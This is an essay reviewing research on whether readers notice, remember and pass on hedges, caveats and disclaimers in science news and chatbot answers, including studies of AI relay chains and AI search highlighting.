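Readers treated the wordings as three groups. They saw the strongest causal claim in direct statements, with verbs such as "makes" or "increases", followed by statements such as "can increase". The lowest group contained "might cause", "linked" and "associated with", which readers did not consistently tell apart. Researchers who study exaggeration in health news had been using a finer scale. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* describes one with seven levels, based on the logic of the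 statements rather than on how readers understand them. A German version of that scale also lost one of its distinctions after pilot testing.

Adams and colleagues' participants noticed the hedge in "might cause". They put the phrase two groups below "causes", whereas readers who passed over "might" would have treated the two alike. The participants did put "might cause" in the lowest group along with "linked", though the first expresses doubt about a cause and the second plainly states a correlation, so they may have missed that finer distinction.

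Readers may also have treated "linked" and "might cause" as equivalent because they read too much into "linked". Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people infer causes from purely correlational wording. When told that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y, they concluded that X causes Y. A reader who takes "linked" as a tentative causal claim will treat it like "might cause" without ignoring any of the words in either phrase.

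The middle group is less relevant to hedging than it looks, because "can" doesn't always express doubt. "Smoking can cause cancer" is a confident statement that smoking causes cancer in some cases. Like "sort of", the word may change the claim without weakening the speaker's commitment to it.

Adams and colleagues showed that readers can respond to a hedge when the task directs them to it. Headlines are short, and anyone who has to rank several will look for the differences. Someone who comes across "may" halfway through a chatbot's answer has no unhedged version of the sentence to compare it with and hasn't been asked to judge the strength of the claim.

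*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) includes a less direct test, in which 29 journalism students were given 16 health press releases and asked which ones deserved a news article. The claim in each release was strong for some students ("Extra testosterone reduces empathy") and weak for others ("Extra testosterone may reduce empathy"). The wording had no effect on which releases the students chose. A few students seem to have noticed it, because they gave the strength of the relationship as a reason for rejecting weakly worded releases 11 times and strongly worded ones 6 times. But the students were judging newsworthiness, and a journalist can want to report a claim while doubting it.

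Readers might also notice a hedge but attribute it to politeness or fear of a lawsuit. Few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected fear of liability, but the researchers had asked them to think about the reason, which people seldom do while reading. The search engine in that study also hedged only half of its answers, and the Japanese results of Rathi and colleagues suggest that people give hedges less weight where hedging is routine.

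### Whole sentences of caution

A single word is easy to overlook, so a writer could express the doubt in a full sentence instead. Most of Bott and colleagues' experiments tested caveats, which they define as whole sentences or longer passages that express caution. Science writers seldom use them, perhaps for fear of confusing or boring people. Only 62 of 428 British health press releases from 2011 included a suitable one.

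There was also a psychological reason to expect caveats to fail. They usually come at the end, after the reader has formed a belief, and beliefs are hard to correct. In the experiments that Bott and colleagues cite, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause.

In the first experiment, 164 people each read nine short science stories. Three stories had no caveat, three ended with a call for more research, and three ended with the same call plus a reason for it, for instance that the task was quite simple. About half of the participants rated how confident the researchers were in their findings, from 0 to 100. The call for more research lowered this rating by 14 points, and the version with a reason lowered it by 19. The other participants rated how interesting the stories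 were, and the caveats changed their ratings by less than one point. A separate group of 99 people rated how cautious the researchers were. The average was 41 without a caveat, 57 with the call for more research and 62 with the version that gave a reason.

Readers, then, can notice explicit caveats without losing interest. The drops in rated confidence were large, at 0.9 and 1.2 standard deviations, but the drop was only 0.36 in a later experiment that used complete press releases with their original caveats. Those texts were longer, so the caveats may have been easier to miss among the other sentences. But the caveats were also more varied and all the readers were young, so length may not be the reason.

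The first experiment made the caveats particularly hard to miss. Participants clicked through each story in five blocks of text, with the caveat always in the last block, and answered the question immediately afterwards. The question was also about the researchers' confidence rather than the reader's own belief, and a reader can correctly report that the researchers were cautious and still be convinced by the finding.

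These experiments don't establish that full sentences work where single words fail. Bott and colleagues tested single words only on the journalism students, whose choices were unaffected by full caveats too. They also point out that a single word such as "may" in the main claim can shape the reader's belief as it forms, whereas a later caveat has to correct it. The advantage of a caveat is that it can explain the doubt.

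The grammar of a caveat might also matter. "This was a very small study" asserts the limitation, while "Whilst this was a very small study, we are optimistic" presents it as background. Bott and colleagues suspect that readers process background less deeply, though they did not test this. If they are right, when a chatbot writes "While the evidence is limited, the drug works well", readers will process the caveat less deeply than the claim that the drug works.

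### Warnings that readers have seen many times

Most of Bott and colleagues' participants read nine stories or fewer. A regular user of a chatbot sees similar cautions hundreds of times. People learn to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be unfounded, an effect called alarm fatigue. A fixed disclaimer under the chat window is the most likely to cause this, because its wording is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

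Tests of disclaimers on chatbots and AI-written text have so far produced little direct evidence of such fatigue. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer was in a banner at the top, in plain or bold type at the end, or absent. Respondents rated how much it had influenced them from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the three positions ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. Todkar interprets a slightly lower rating for banners above the paragraphs about AI (3.11) as a sign that people had become blind to them.

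But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence 3.12 on average. If they reported being influenced by something that wasn't there, the ratings can't show who noticed the disclaimer, let alone who had grown used to it.

Experiments that record what people do are more informative. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context.

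On the logic questions, the reminder significantly improved the ratio of how often people accepted right advice to how often they accepted wrong advice. On the jar questions, people gave the advice less weight but got no better at telling when to follow it. A reminder that is the same on every answer can't show people which advice to reject. It probably helped on the logic questions by making people think again, as Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges seem to have done. Thinking again is less useful for the jar questions because many of the beans are hidden.

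Another group saw GPT-4o's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. Of the three methods that Bo, Wan and Anderson tried, this had the least effect on reliance, although a cue tied to particular words might be expected to be more useful than a general reminder. However, the colours reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, and an improbable word is not necessarily false.

Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested the same idea in a university course on databases, where 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks. The students answered the first question on their own and could then revise their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. The help was often misleading, and the average mark fell by 0.10 out of 1, while students' confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The tutor ended its replies to some of the students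 with a warning about its limitations. The table gives the averages with and without these warnings, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warnings had no effect.

| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Changes made to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 | 0.03 |

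The students who saw disclaimers lost fewer marks, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They also wrote significantly longer messages, possibly because the warnings prompted them to explain their questions more fully. None of the students mentioned the disclaimers in their comments at the end. The results suggest, but do not establish, that the disclaimers helped.

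The tutor also worded each disclaimer itself and put it inside the reply. Students may therefore have found these disclaimers harder to ignore than a fixed line at the bottom of the screen. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest varying disclaimers in this way to make their effect last longer.

Both teams warn that the benefit may wear off through habituation, but neither experiment was long enough to measure this. One used four questions and the other a single assignment. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary on health messages, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) knew of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust.

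All three disclaimer studies tested warnings about a whole answer, so we can't apply their results to hedges in single sentences. A disclaimer is easier to notice than a "may" because it has its own sentence or line. It is also safer to ignore, because it doesn't distinguish one claim from another. If a chatbot hedges only its weaker claims, its hedges remain informative no matter how often a reader has seen them. Steyvers and colleagues' participants each judged 40 answers, and the wording still had a strong effect on average. Habituation is more likely when a chatbot hedges almost everything, because its hedges then do little more than a disclaimer to distinguish one claim from another.

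### Which claim the hedge covers

A reader who heeds a hedge must still work out what it applies to. "May" covers both effects in "the drug may reduce pain and swelling", but only the pain relief in "the drug may reduce pain and is safe in pregnancy". The reader also has to doubt anything that depends on the hedged claim. Suppose an answer says that a patient's gene variant "probably" slows the breakdown of a drug, and then states plainly that the patient needs a lower dose. A reader who doubts only the first claim will be too sure about the dose.

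Another of Bott and colleagues' experiments suggests that readers can respond to a caveat without working out what it limits. Some stories ended with a caveat that placed no limit on the findings. For example, a story about testosterone and empathy ended with the caveat that testosterone had also increased activity in a certain brain area. People still rated the confidence of the researchers in the story 6 points lower than when there was no caveat. When the same fact was introduced with "In an exciting development", the rating did not fall. Readers were responding to the word "caveat", or to similar phrases such as "one limitation", rather than to what followed.

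Sherman Kent's colleagues also objected that readers take in only the general feel of a passage. This does little harm in a short news story with one main finding, because the doubt obviously applies to that finding. In an answer with 40 claims, a general impression of caution would leave readers doubting the hedged claims too little and the plain ones too much. Bott and colleagues suggest that giving a reason for the doubt might keep readers from applying it to everything the source says. Their specific caveats lowered ratings more than their general ones, but participants rated their confidence in the findings as a whole, so the experiment couldn't show which claims they doubted more.

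## What happens to a hedge in memory and retelling

In most experiments on hedging, people answer questions moments after they read a claim. But people often use a chatbot's answer days later, when they see a doctor, write a report or come across the same claim elsewhere. By then, a reader who doubted a hedged claim may have forgotten the hedge, or may remember it but no longer take it into account. The reader or another AI system can also leave out the hedge when passing the claim on.

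### Ratings two days later

*When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019) reports four studies in which people read statements with qualifiers such as "likely" or "improbable". Two days later, they rated how true those statements were, along with statements they had never seen. They rated the statements they had seen as more likely to be true than the new ones. This held in the first study, where the qualifiers included opposites such as "certain" and "impossible", and in the other three, where every qualifier cast doubt on its statement.

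The last three studies matter most because readers came to believe claims more after seeing them called "improbable" or "impossible." "Probable" should increase belief, because it implies some evidence for a claim. The other two words imply evidence against it, so they should make a reader with no prior opinion believe it less. Because they had the opposite effect, a chatbot that mentions an unlikely diagnosis to dismiss it could leave a reader more inclined to believe it two days later than if it had never brought it up.

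However, a comparison with new statements doesn't measure the discount. Suppose people give an unfamiliar claim a 50% chance of being true, and 65% if they read it as a plain statement two days ago. If they give it 55% after reading it with the qualifier "improbable", they believe it more than a new claim, but a 10-point discount remains. If they give it 65%, the discount is gone. Both outcomes fit the finding that people believed qualified statements more than new ones. According to the paper's subtitle, qualifying language does not influence later judgments, which is the second outcome. Establishing that would require comparing statements people had read with different qualifiers, or with none.

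Stanley and colleagues explain their result by fluency, or how easily people process a text. People read a sentence more easily the second time, and they tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. The qualifier has little effect on how easily they read the statement two days later, so it has little influence on a judgment based on ease.

Three additional studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people still remembered the qualifiers, which counts against the simpler explanation that they had forgotten them. Stanley and colleagues also found that people read the statements more easily if they had seen them before. Designers may therefore not solve the problem by making hedges more memorable, since readers may remember a hedge and still not use it when they judge the claim.

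*Illusory implications* (2025) goes further than the fluency account, arguing that merely coming across an idea can create a belief, not just a feeling of ease. One sign of this would be a change in how people rate related statements they have never read. A reader who came to believe a hedged claim in this way might also believe what follows from it.

### How strong the effect of repetition is

Psychologists call the tendency to believe repeated statements the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for publication bias, repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect did not differ significantly between exact repetition and paraphrase, so a reader who sees a chatbot's claim again in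 other words may be affected too.

Ye and colleagues' results on signs of doubt conflict with those of Stanley and colleagues. Repetition raised belief by 0.43 standard deviations when nothing indicated whether a statement was true, but lowered it by 0.18 when something at the first reading, such as a correction or an unreliable source, suggested that the statement was false. Qualifiers that cast doubt were among the signs that significantly reduced the effect of repetition. Their estimated reduction of 0.57 would be enough to cancel the effect, but the estimate comes from only seven results, and Ye and colleagues advise caution. They also had too little data to test whether influences on the effect depended on each other, such as whether a qualifier's influence changed with the delay.

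The delay may matter a great deal. Repetition raised belief by only 0.10 standard deviations when people had to judge whether statements were true as they first read them, compared with 0.47 when they simply read or listened. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which this protection mostly disappeared after about two days, the interval Stanley and colleagues used. If hedges work partly by making readers consider whether a claim is true, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, their benefit could fade just as quickly.

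Headlines phrased as questions are a similar case, because a question commits the writer to even less than a hedge does. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe two earlier studies in which people saw headlines as statements or as questions and later rated them all as statements. Repetition raised belief in headlines first seen as statements, but not in those first seen as questions. The researchers attributed this to questions making people think about accuracy. However, the participants already knew which headlines were true, so thinking about accuracy gave them the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug doesn't have that knowledge.

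### Whether people believe first and doubt later

What happens to a hedge also depends on how memory stores doubt. Descartes held that people can understand a claim without accepting it, and decide afterwards whether it is true. Spinoza held that to understand a claim is to believe it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues applied this debate to memory. On the Spinozan account, people mark only false claims in memory and treat everything unmarked as true, so if something prevents them from marking a false claim, they will remember it as true.

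Gilbert and colleagues tested this with statements such as "a monishna is a star", which supposedly translated Hopi words. Participants then learned whether each translation was true or false, and on some trials a second task interrupted them at that moment. The interruption made them worse at identifying the false statements later, but not the true ones. If hedges work the same way, a reader in a hurry will take in the claim without adding the doubt.

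The psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder objected that these scores mix memory with guessing. Suppose people remember the right label for half the true statements and half the false ones, and guess "true" 80% of the time for the rest. They will label 90% of the true statements correctly (50 + 40) but only 60% of the false ones (50 + 10), even though they remember both equally well.

The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated the experiment and got raw scores that matched Gilbert's. But when they used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, they found that the interruption had impaired memory for "true" labels but not for "false" ones, and had made people more likely to guess "true". The researchers concluded that people can mark claims as either true or false, and do so when the information is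 useful.

A later experiment by Nadarevic and Bell (2024), *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, supports them. It showed 208 people 60 claims about fictitious products, such as a jam without additives. Most claims had a badge marking them true or false, but 12 had none because nobody had checked them. One group saw mostly "true" badges and the other mostly "false" ones. The table gives the estimated chance, corrected for guessing, that someone who recognised a claim also remembered its status.

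| Status of the claim | Group with mostly true claims | Group with mostly false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 62% | 61% |
| False | 66% | 57% |
| Unchecked | 26% | 36% |

People remembered truth and falsity about equally well, which counts against the Spinozan account. But hedges rarely mark a claim as false. They leave its truth open, as the missing badge did, and people remembered that status much less well. The missing badge may have been hard to remember because there was nothing to see. Nadarevic and Erdfelder avoided this problem in a trivia experiment by showing the word "uncertain" on the screen after a third of the statements. About 20 minutes later, people remembered that label significantly less well than "true" or "false". In the Hopi experiment, people remembered "uncertain" less well than "true" but about as well as "false".

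The effect of forgetting a label depends on what people then assume. When Nadarevic and Bell's participants guessed whether a claim was true or false, they guessed "true" about 70% of the time if they had seen mostly true claims, and about 27% of the time if they had seen mostly false ones. A reader who thinks a chatbot is usually right will probably also assume a claim is true after forgetting that the chatbot hedged it. This is a sensible guess for a single claim, but it leads the reader to treat hedged and plain claims alike.

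Gilbert's critics have the better evidence about what people remember, but what people remember doesn't show what they believe. Pantazi and colleagues cite many studies in which people judged themselves and others using information they had been explicitly told was false. Stanley and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens with qualifiers.

### When the reason for doubt fades

In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, the trustworthy sources changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because more students had come to agree with the untrustworthy sources. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason for doubting a message, or stop connecting it with the message, sooner than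 they forget the message itself.

A hedge could also produce a sleeper effect. Suppose readers think a claim is 85% likely to be true after a plain statement and 70% likely after a hedged one. If both figures fall to 65% a month later, the discount has disappeared, but only because readers remember less of everything. In a sleeper effect, belief in the hedged claim would rise above 70%. To detect it, researchers would need ratings at two points in time, from people who read the hedged version and people who read the plain one.

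*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports an experiment in which some statements carried a label attributing them to an advertisement or a scientific study. The labels had no significant effect on how true people later thought the statements were, although people rated the advertising claims slightly lower. Judged from later ratings alone, this could mean that people had stopped connecting the statements with their sources, or that the labels had never affected belief.

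Readers may remember a hedge inside a sentence longer than a source label, because they take in "may reduce pain" as one phrase. Caveats at the end of an article are more like the sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, since readers have to store them separately and connect them with the right claim. Bott and colleagues found that caveats had large effects on ratings made right after reading. Those effects could therefore shrink more over time than the effects of single words, but no experiment described here has compared the two after a delay.

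### What listeners pass on

Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, had participants listen to spontaneous speech that contained precise quantities. Some quantities had a hedge, some had the word "like" in front ("like, twenty"), and some had neither. When participants retold what they had heard to another person, they were less likely to include the hedged quantities than either of the other kinds. This suggests that they processed at least some of the hedges.

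Listeners still remembered the hedged details. In a second experiment, participants answered questions on their own and remembered hedged details better than details marked with "like". Liu and Fox Tree conclude that listeners use hedges to decide which information is reliable enough to repeat. Together, the two results suggest that listeners do process hedges, because they treated the hedged details differently and still knew them.

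Because the second result comes from a comparison with "like", it doesn't show that people remember hedged details better than plain ones, although the paper's title might suggest that it does. Hesitations seem no more reliable as an aid to memory. Bibyk, Fazio and Watson, in *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, found that hesitations did not always improve recall but did affect whether people judged a sentence to be true. The cause may have been what listeners inferred about the speaker rather than how easily they processed the sentence.

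People may also leave out hedged details to protect their reputation. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* (2025) reports that hedges made speakers seem less knowledgeable, whatever their level of authority. Leaving out a doubtful number avoids both the risk of sounding unsure by keeping the hedge and the risk of being wrong by dropping it. More generally, *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling* argues that what people retell depends on their goals and audience as well as their memory.

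Leaving out hedged claims can make a retelling more accurate than the original answer, even if the reader drops every hedge. In the earlier example, 27 of the 30 plain claims and 6 of the 10 hedged ones were true. Suppose the reader tells a friend 80% of the plain claims and 50% of the hedged ones, and states them all plainly. The friend hears 24 plain claims and 5 that were once hedged. On average, 21.6 + 3 = 24.6 of these are true, or 85%, compared with 82.5% of the claims in the original answer. However, the friend can't tell which 5 claims were the weaker ones.

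Retelling also changes the teller's own memory. According to *Remembering and Communicating Climate Change Narratives*, people strengthen their memory of what they retell, while their memory of what they leave out decays. A reader who often discusses a chatbot's answer but leaves out the hedged claims may therefore forget them, which is safer than remembering them without their hedges. But if the reader repeats a claim without its hedge, each retelling strengthens their memory of the unhedged version.

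Liu and Fox Tree studied speech, but readers often share a chatbot's answer by copying and pasting it, which preserves the hedges. They can also ask an AI system to shorten the answer first.

### Hedges in AI relays and summaries

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what happens when AI systems pass text to one another. They used chains of 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent received the previous agent's text and was told to share the important parts with the next.

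Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries through a chain of retellings, and about 9 survived to the end. The place name always survived, whereas the hedges had a half-life of one step. The researchers infer that tentative claims reach the end of the chain as plain statements. But they counted only two phrases as hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second doesn't mark a claim as uncertain. The article's three tracked claims also had a half-life of one step, so some hedges may have disappeared along with the claims they covered, which wouldn't mislead readers.

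Their second study gives clearer evidence. It used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged ("remains speculative") to extremely assertive ("biological certainty"). On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The agents made the hedged texts more confident and toned down the assertive ones by a larger amount. If an answer's hedged and plain claims converged this way, its readers could no longer tell which ones to doubt. But each text went through its own chains, so the study doesn't show how agents treat hedged and plain claims within one answer.

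Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested two of the sweetener texts, one hedged and one assertive, on about 200 people. Participants read both texts either in their original form or after 100 steps and a final rewrite for human readers. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
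| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Trust rose after the relay for both texts, from 3.56 to 4.30 for the hedged text, which had lost its hedges, and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the assertive text, which had become less assertive. A dislike of both extremes, or other improvements the agents made to the writing, would explain this better than the loss of hedges. People were also no more willing to use sweeteners after reading the relayed texts. The experiment shows that readers can trust a text more after its original level of certainty has been lost, and readers would not be able to tell from the relayed version alone that it had changed.

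In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that AI summaries of scientific research often made broader claims than the original texts. This error differs from dropping a hedge, because a summary can add a hedge and still overgeneralise. For example, a study might find that a drug helped the adults in one trial, and a summary might say the drug "may help patients". A reader who notices the "may" will doubt whether the drug works, but won't know that the finding was only about adults.

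Some caution may be missing before an AI system starts writing, because paywalls can leave it with only the abstract of a scientific paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly the main result was stated in each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so a system that saw only the abstract would get a more confident version. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. The model rated the articles but did not summarize them, so it remains to be tested whether summaries based on abstracts contain fewer hedges than summaries based on full papers.

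## The view that hedges lower trust in correct content

A hedge that readers notice and remember could still do harm if it makes them doubt correct claims that the chatbot stated plainly. Even a small effect of this kind would matter when most of an answer is plain. In the earlier example, the hedges lowered the reader's belief by 15 percentage points for each of the 6 true hedged claims and by only 3 for each of the 27 true plain ones. But the total losses were almost equal, at 0.90 of a true claim (6 × 0.15) for the hedged claims and 0.81 (27 × 0.03) for the plain ones.

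Hedges could lower trust in correct content if readers take them as evidence about the source. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but" may decide that the chatbot knows little about the subject and then believe the rest of its answer a little less. Most of the relevant research tests only whether hedging makes a source seem less knowledgeable or less trustworthy.

### Powerless speech

Some of the oldest evidence comes from courtrooms. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) describe more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina. Witnesses who hedged often also tended to say "um", call the lawyer "sir", answer in the rising tone of a question and overuse words like "definitely". The researchers called this the "powerless" style because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Women also used it more than men.

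Actors then recorded the testimony of a passenger in an ambulance that had collided with a car. They recorded it in the powerless style and in a more direct, "powerful" style, each once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The facts were the same in all four recordings. Each of 96 students heard one recording. The table gives their average ratings of the witness on a scale from −5 to 5.

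| | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

These differences, all of them significant, suggest that a witness who expresses doubt about details can damage her whole testimony. A witness who says that it "seems like" she waited about twenty minutes has given nobody a reason to question her honesty, but the students had less trust in witnesses who talked this way.

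However, the two styles differed in more than hedges. The woman's powerless recording had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers such as "very", while her powerful one had 2 hedges, 13 hesitations and no intensifiers. The students may also have looked down on the witness because the powerless style suggested a lack of education. That would explain why ratings of competence and intelligence fell further than ratings of trustworthiness. A chatbot doesn't write "um", and a few hedges don't make fluent prose sound uneducated.

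*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested hedges and hesitations without the rest of the powerless style, again in a simulated trial. Listeners rated speakers who used few hedges and few hesitations as the most authoritative and attractive. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* reports that the effect of hedges on a speaker's apparent authority depended on how expert the speaker was. How much authority a chatbot loses by hedging may therefore depend on what the reader already thinks of it.

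### Confident advisers

People also seem to prefer confident advisers when the advisers differ only in the probabilities they give. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

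Suppose a calibrated adviser and an overconfident one recommend the same ten stocks, and seven rise. The calibrated adviser gave each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the overconfident one gave each 90%. They were right equally often, but the calibrated adviser's probabilities were more accurate. Price and Stone found that students nevertheless took confidence as a sign of knowledge. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct judgments students thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic. A reader who uses it will think a chatbot that hedges honestly knows less than one that doesn't hedge.

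Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argue that people dislike advisers who say they are unsure, but don't dislike uncertain advice itself. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they report 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, most favoured the one whose advice included some uncertainty.

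Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always significant.

If this distinction is right, chatbots could avoid most of the loss of trust by attributing the doubt to the evidence instead of to themselves. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again and impersonal ones did not. But the impersonal hedge "probably" may still be a problem, and it is an obvious choice for a chatbot designed to sound natural. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the 2018 research, mentions as an exception to the main finding that participants disliked it when advisers who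 seemed confident added "probably".

The advice in these studies also concerned events that nobody could be sure about. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty about the future from uncertainty about facts that somebody could, at least in theory, establish. An adviser who gives a team a 60% chance of winning may know everything there is to know. But when a chatbot writes that two drugs "probably" interact, a pharmacist could look up the answer, so the hedge is more likely to lower readers' trust.

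### Which hedges count against the source

A hedge's effect depends on its wording as well as on what the doubt is about, as Oba and Berger's comparison of "guess" with "believe" showed. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a 2008 study by Durik and colleagues that compared colloquial hedges, such as "sort of", with professional ones, such as "may". Colloquial hedges gave people a worse impression of the communicator than no hedges did, but only among participants who scored lower on scientific reasoning. Professional hedges had no such effect.

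Durik and colleagues' participants may have disliked vague or informal language rather than expressions of doubt, since "sort of" makes a claim less precise, while "may" makes it less certain. Gretton and Mastroianni also cite several studies in which words such as "might" and "could" did not affect trust in the source. On this evidence, the single-word hedges common in scientific writing are among the least likely to make a chatbot seem untrustworthy.

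The effect of a hedge probably also depends on whether it qualifies a fact or an interpretation. A researcher who writes that some results "may mean that the drug works" is being careful, but writing that the trial "may have included 200 patients" suggests they don't know their own data. A chatbot that hedges the date of a famous battle gives readers more reason to doubt its other claims than one that hedges an explanation of why the battle was lost.

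### Highlighted doubt in AI search answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest test with AI-written text. Their preregistered experiment had 4,927 participants in the United States, broadly representative of the adult population, though only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of all adults. Each person rated nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, each two or three short paragraphs long, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines.

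Different groups of participants saw the same text with different additions. For one group, the researchers highlighted a claim in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in green if a valid reference supported it. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Another group saw references with links instead of highlights.

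The table shows the effects on two seven-point scales. "Trust" is the average of five ratings of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| | Trust | Willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights, compared with plain text | −0.157* | −0.179* |
| Orange only, compared with orange and green | −0.338* | −0.490* |
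| References, compared with plain text | +0.091* | +0.121* |
| Invalid references, compared with valid ones | −0.021 | −0.008 |

Highlighting had a small average effect on trust, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Telling people that the same text did not come from an AI system had an even smaller effect, raising trust by 0.043 points.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". Their figures support this only for low confidence. No group saw green highlights alone, so the experiment can't show what they do by themselves. The figures also suggest that green offset orange almost completely. If about half of the highlighted answers were orange only, then orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points compared with plain text, and the two colours together left it about the same. (The average of −0.33 and +0.01 is −0.16, and the difference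 between them is 0.34.)

An answer with hedges is more like the orange-only version, because nothing marks its plain claims as well supported. Adding "certainly" to those claims might not work as well as green highlights, which showed readers that other sources agreed. Teigen found that people trusted a statement less when it mentioned certainty.

Lower trust in these answers was partly justified. The researchers had put the orange highlights on claims with evidence against them, and people rated each answer as a whole. If an answer has ten claims and a reader's belief in three highlighted ones falls by 30 points each, average belief in the answer falls by 9 points, even though belief in the other seven is unchanged. Li and Aral had also noticed errors in two of the nine answers. The one about inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation,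 and the one about vaccines gave the wrong age range for a booster. Highlighting significantly lowered trust in both and in three others.

References raised trust even when one of them was faulty. In seven answers, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust ratings hardly changed. The answer about inflation cited an article on how governments fight deflation, yet people still trusted the answer more with its references than without them. A company that judged its designs by users' trust ratings would therefore have a reason to remove accurate warnings and little reason to check its links.

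### Scientists who admit limitations

Research on science news is more favourable to admitting doubt. In a 2008 experiment by Jakob Jensen, which Gretton and Mastroianni describe, students read news articles about cancer research, such as a study of whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. Some articles covered the limitations of the research in much more detail than others. Students rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when the scientists pointed out the limitations of their own research. Ratings of expertise did not change.

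The result held up only in part when researchers repeated the experiment with people in shopping malls. The journalists gained credibility but the scientists did not, which is still no evidence that hedging lowers credibility. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, reports a separate experiment with 1,082 participants and four news stories. People were significantly less fatalistic about cancer when the stories included limitations.

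Admitting limitations can also lower trust. Gretton and Mastroianni cite an experiment in which a scientist estimated how many people had long COVID and then described the result as "of limited significance". People trusted this scientist less than one who gave no such warning, although they didn't rate the scientist as less competent or less honest. The wording may have been too strong, since it nearly withdrew the estimate.

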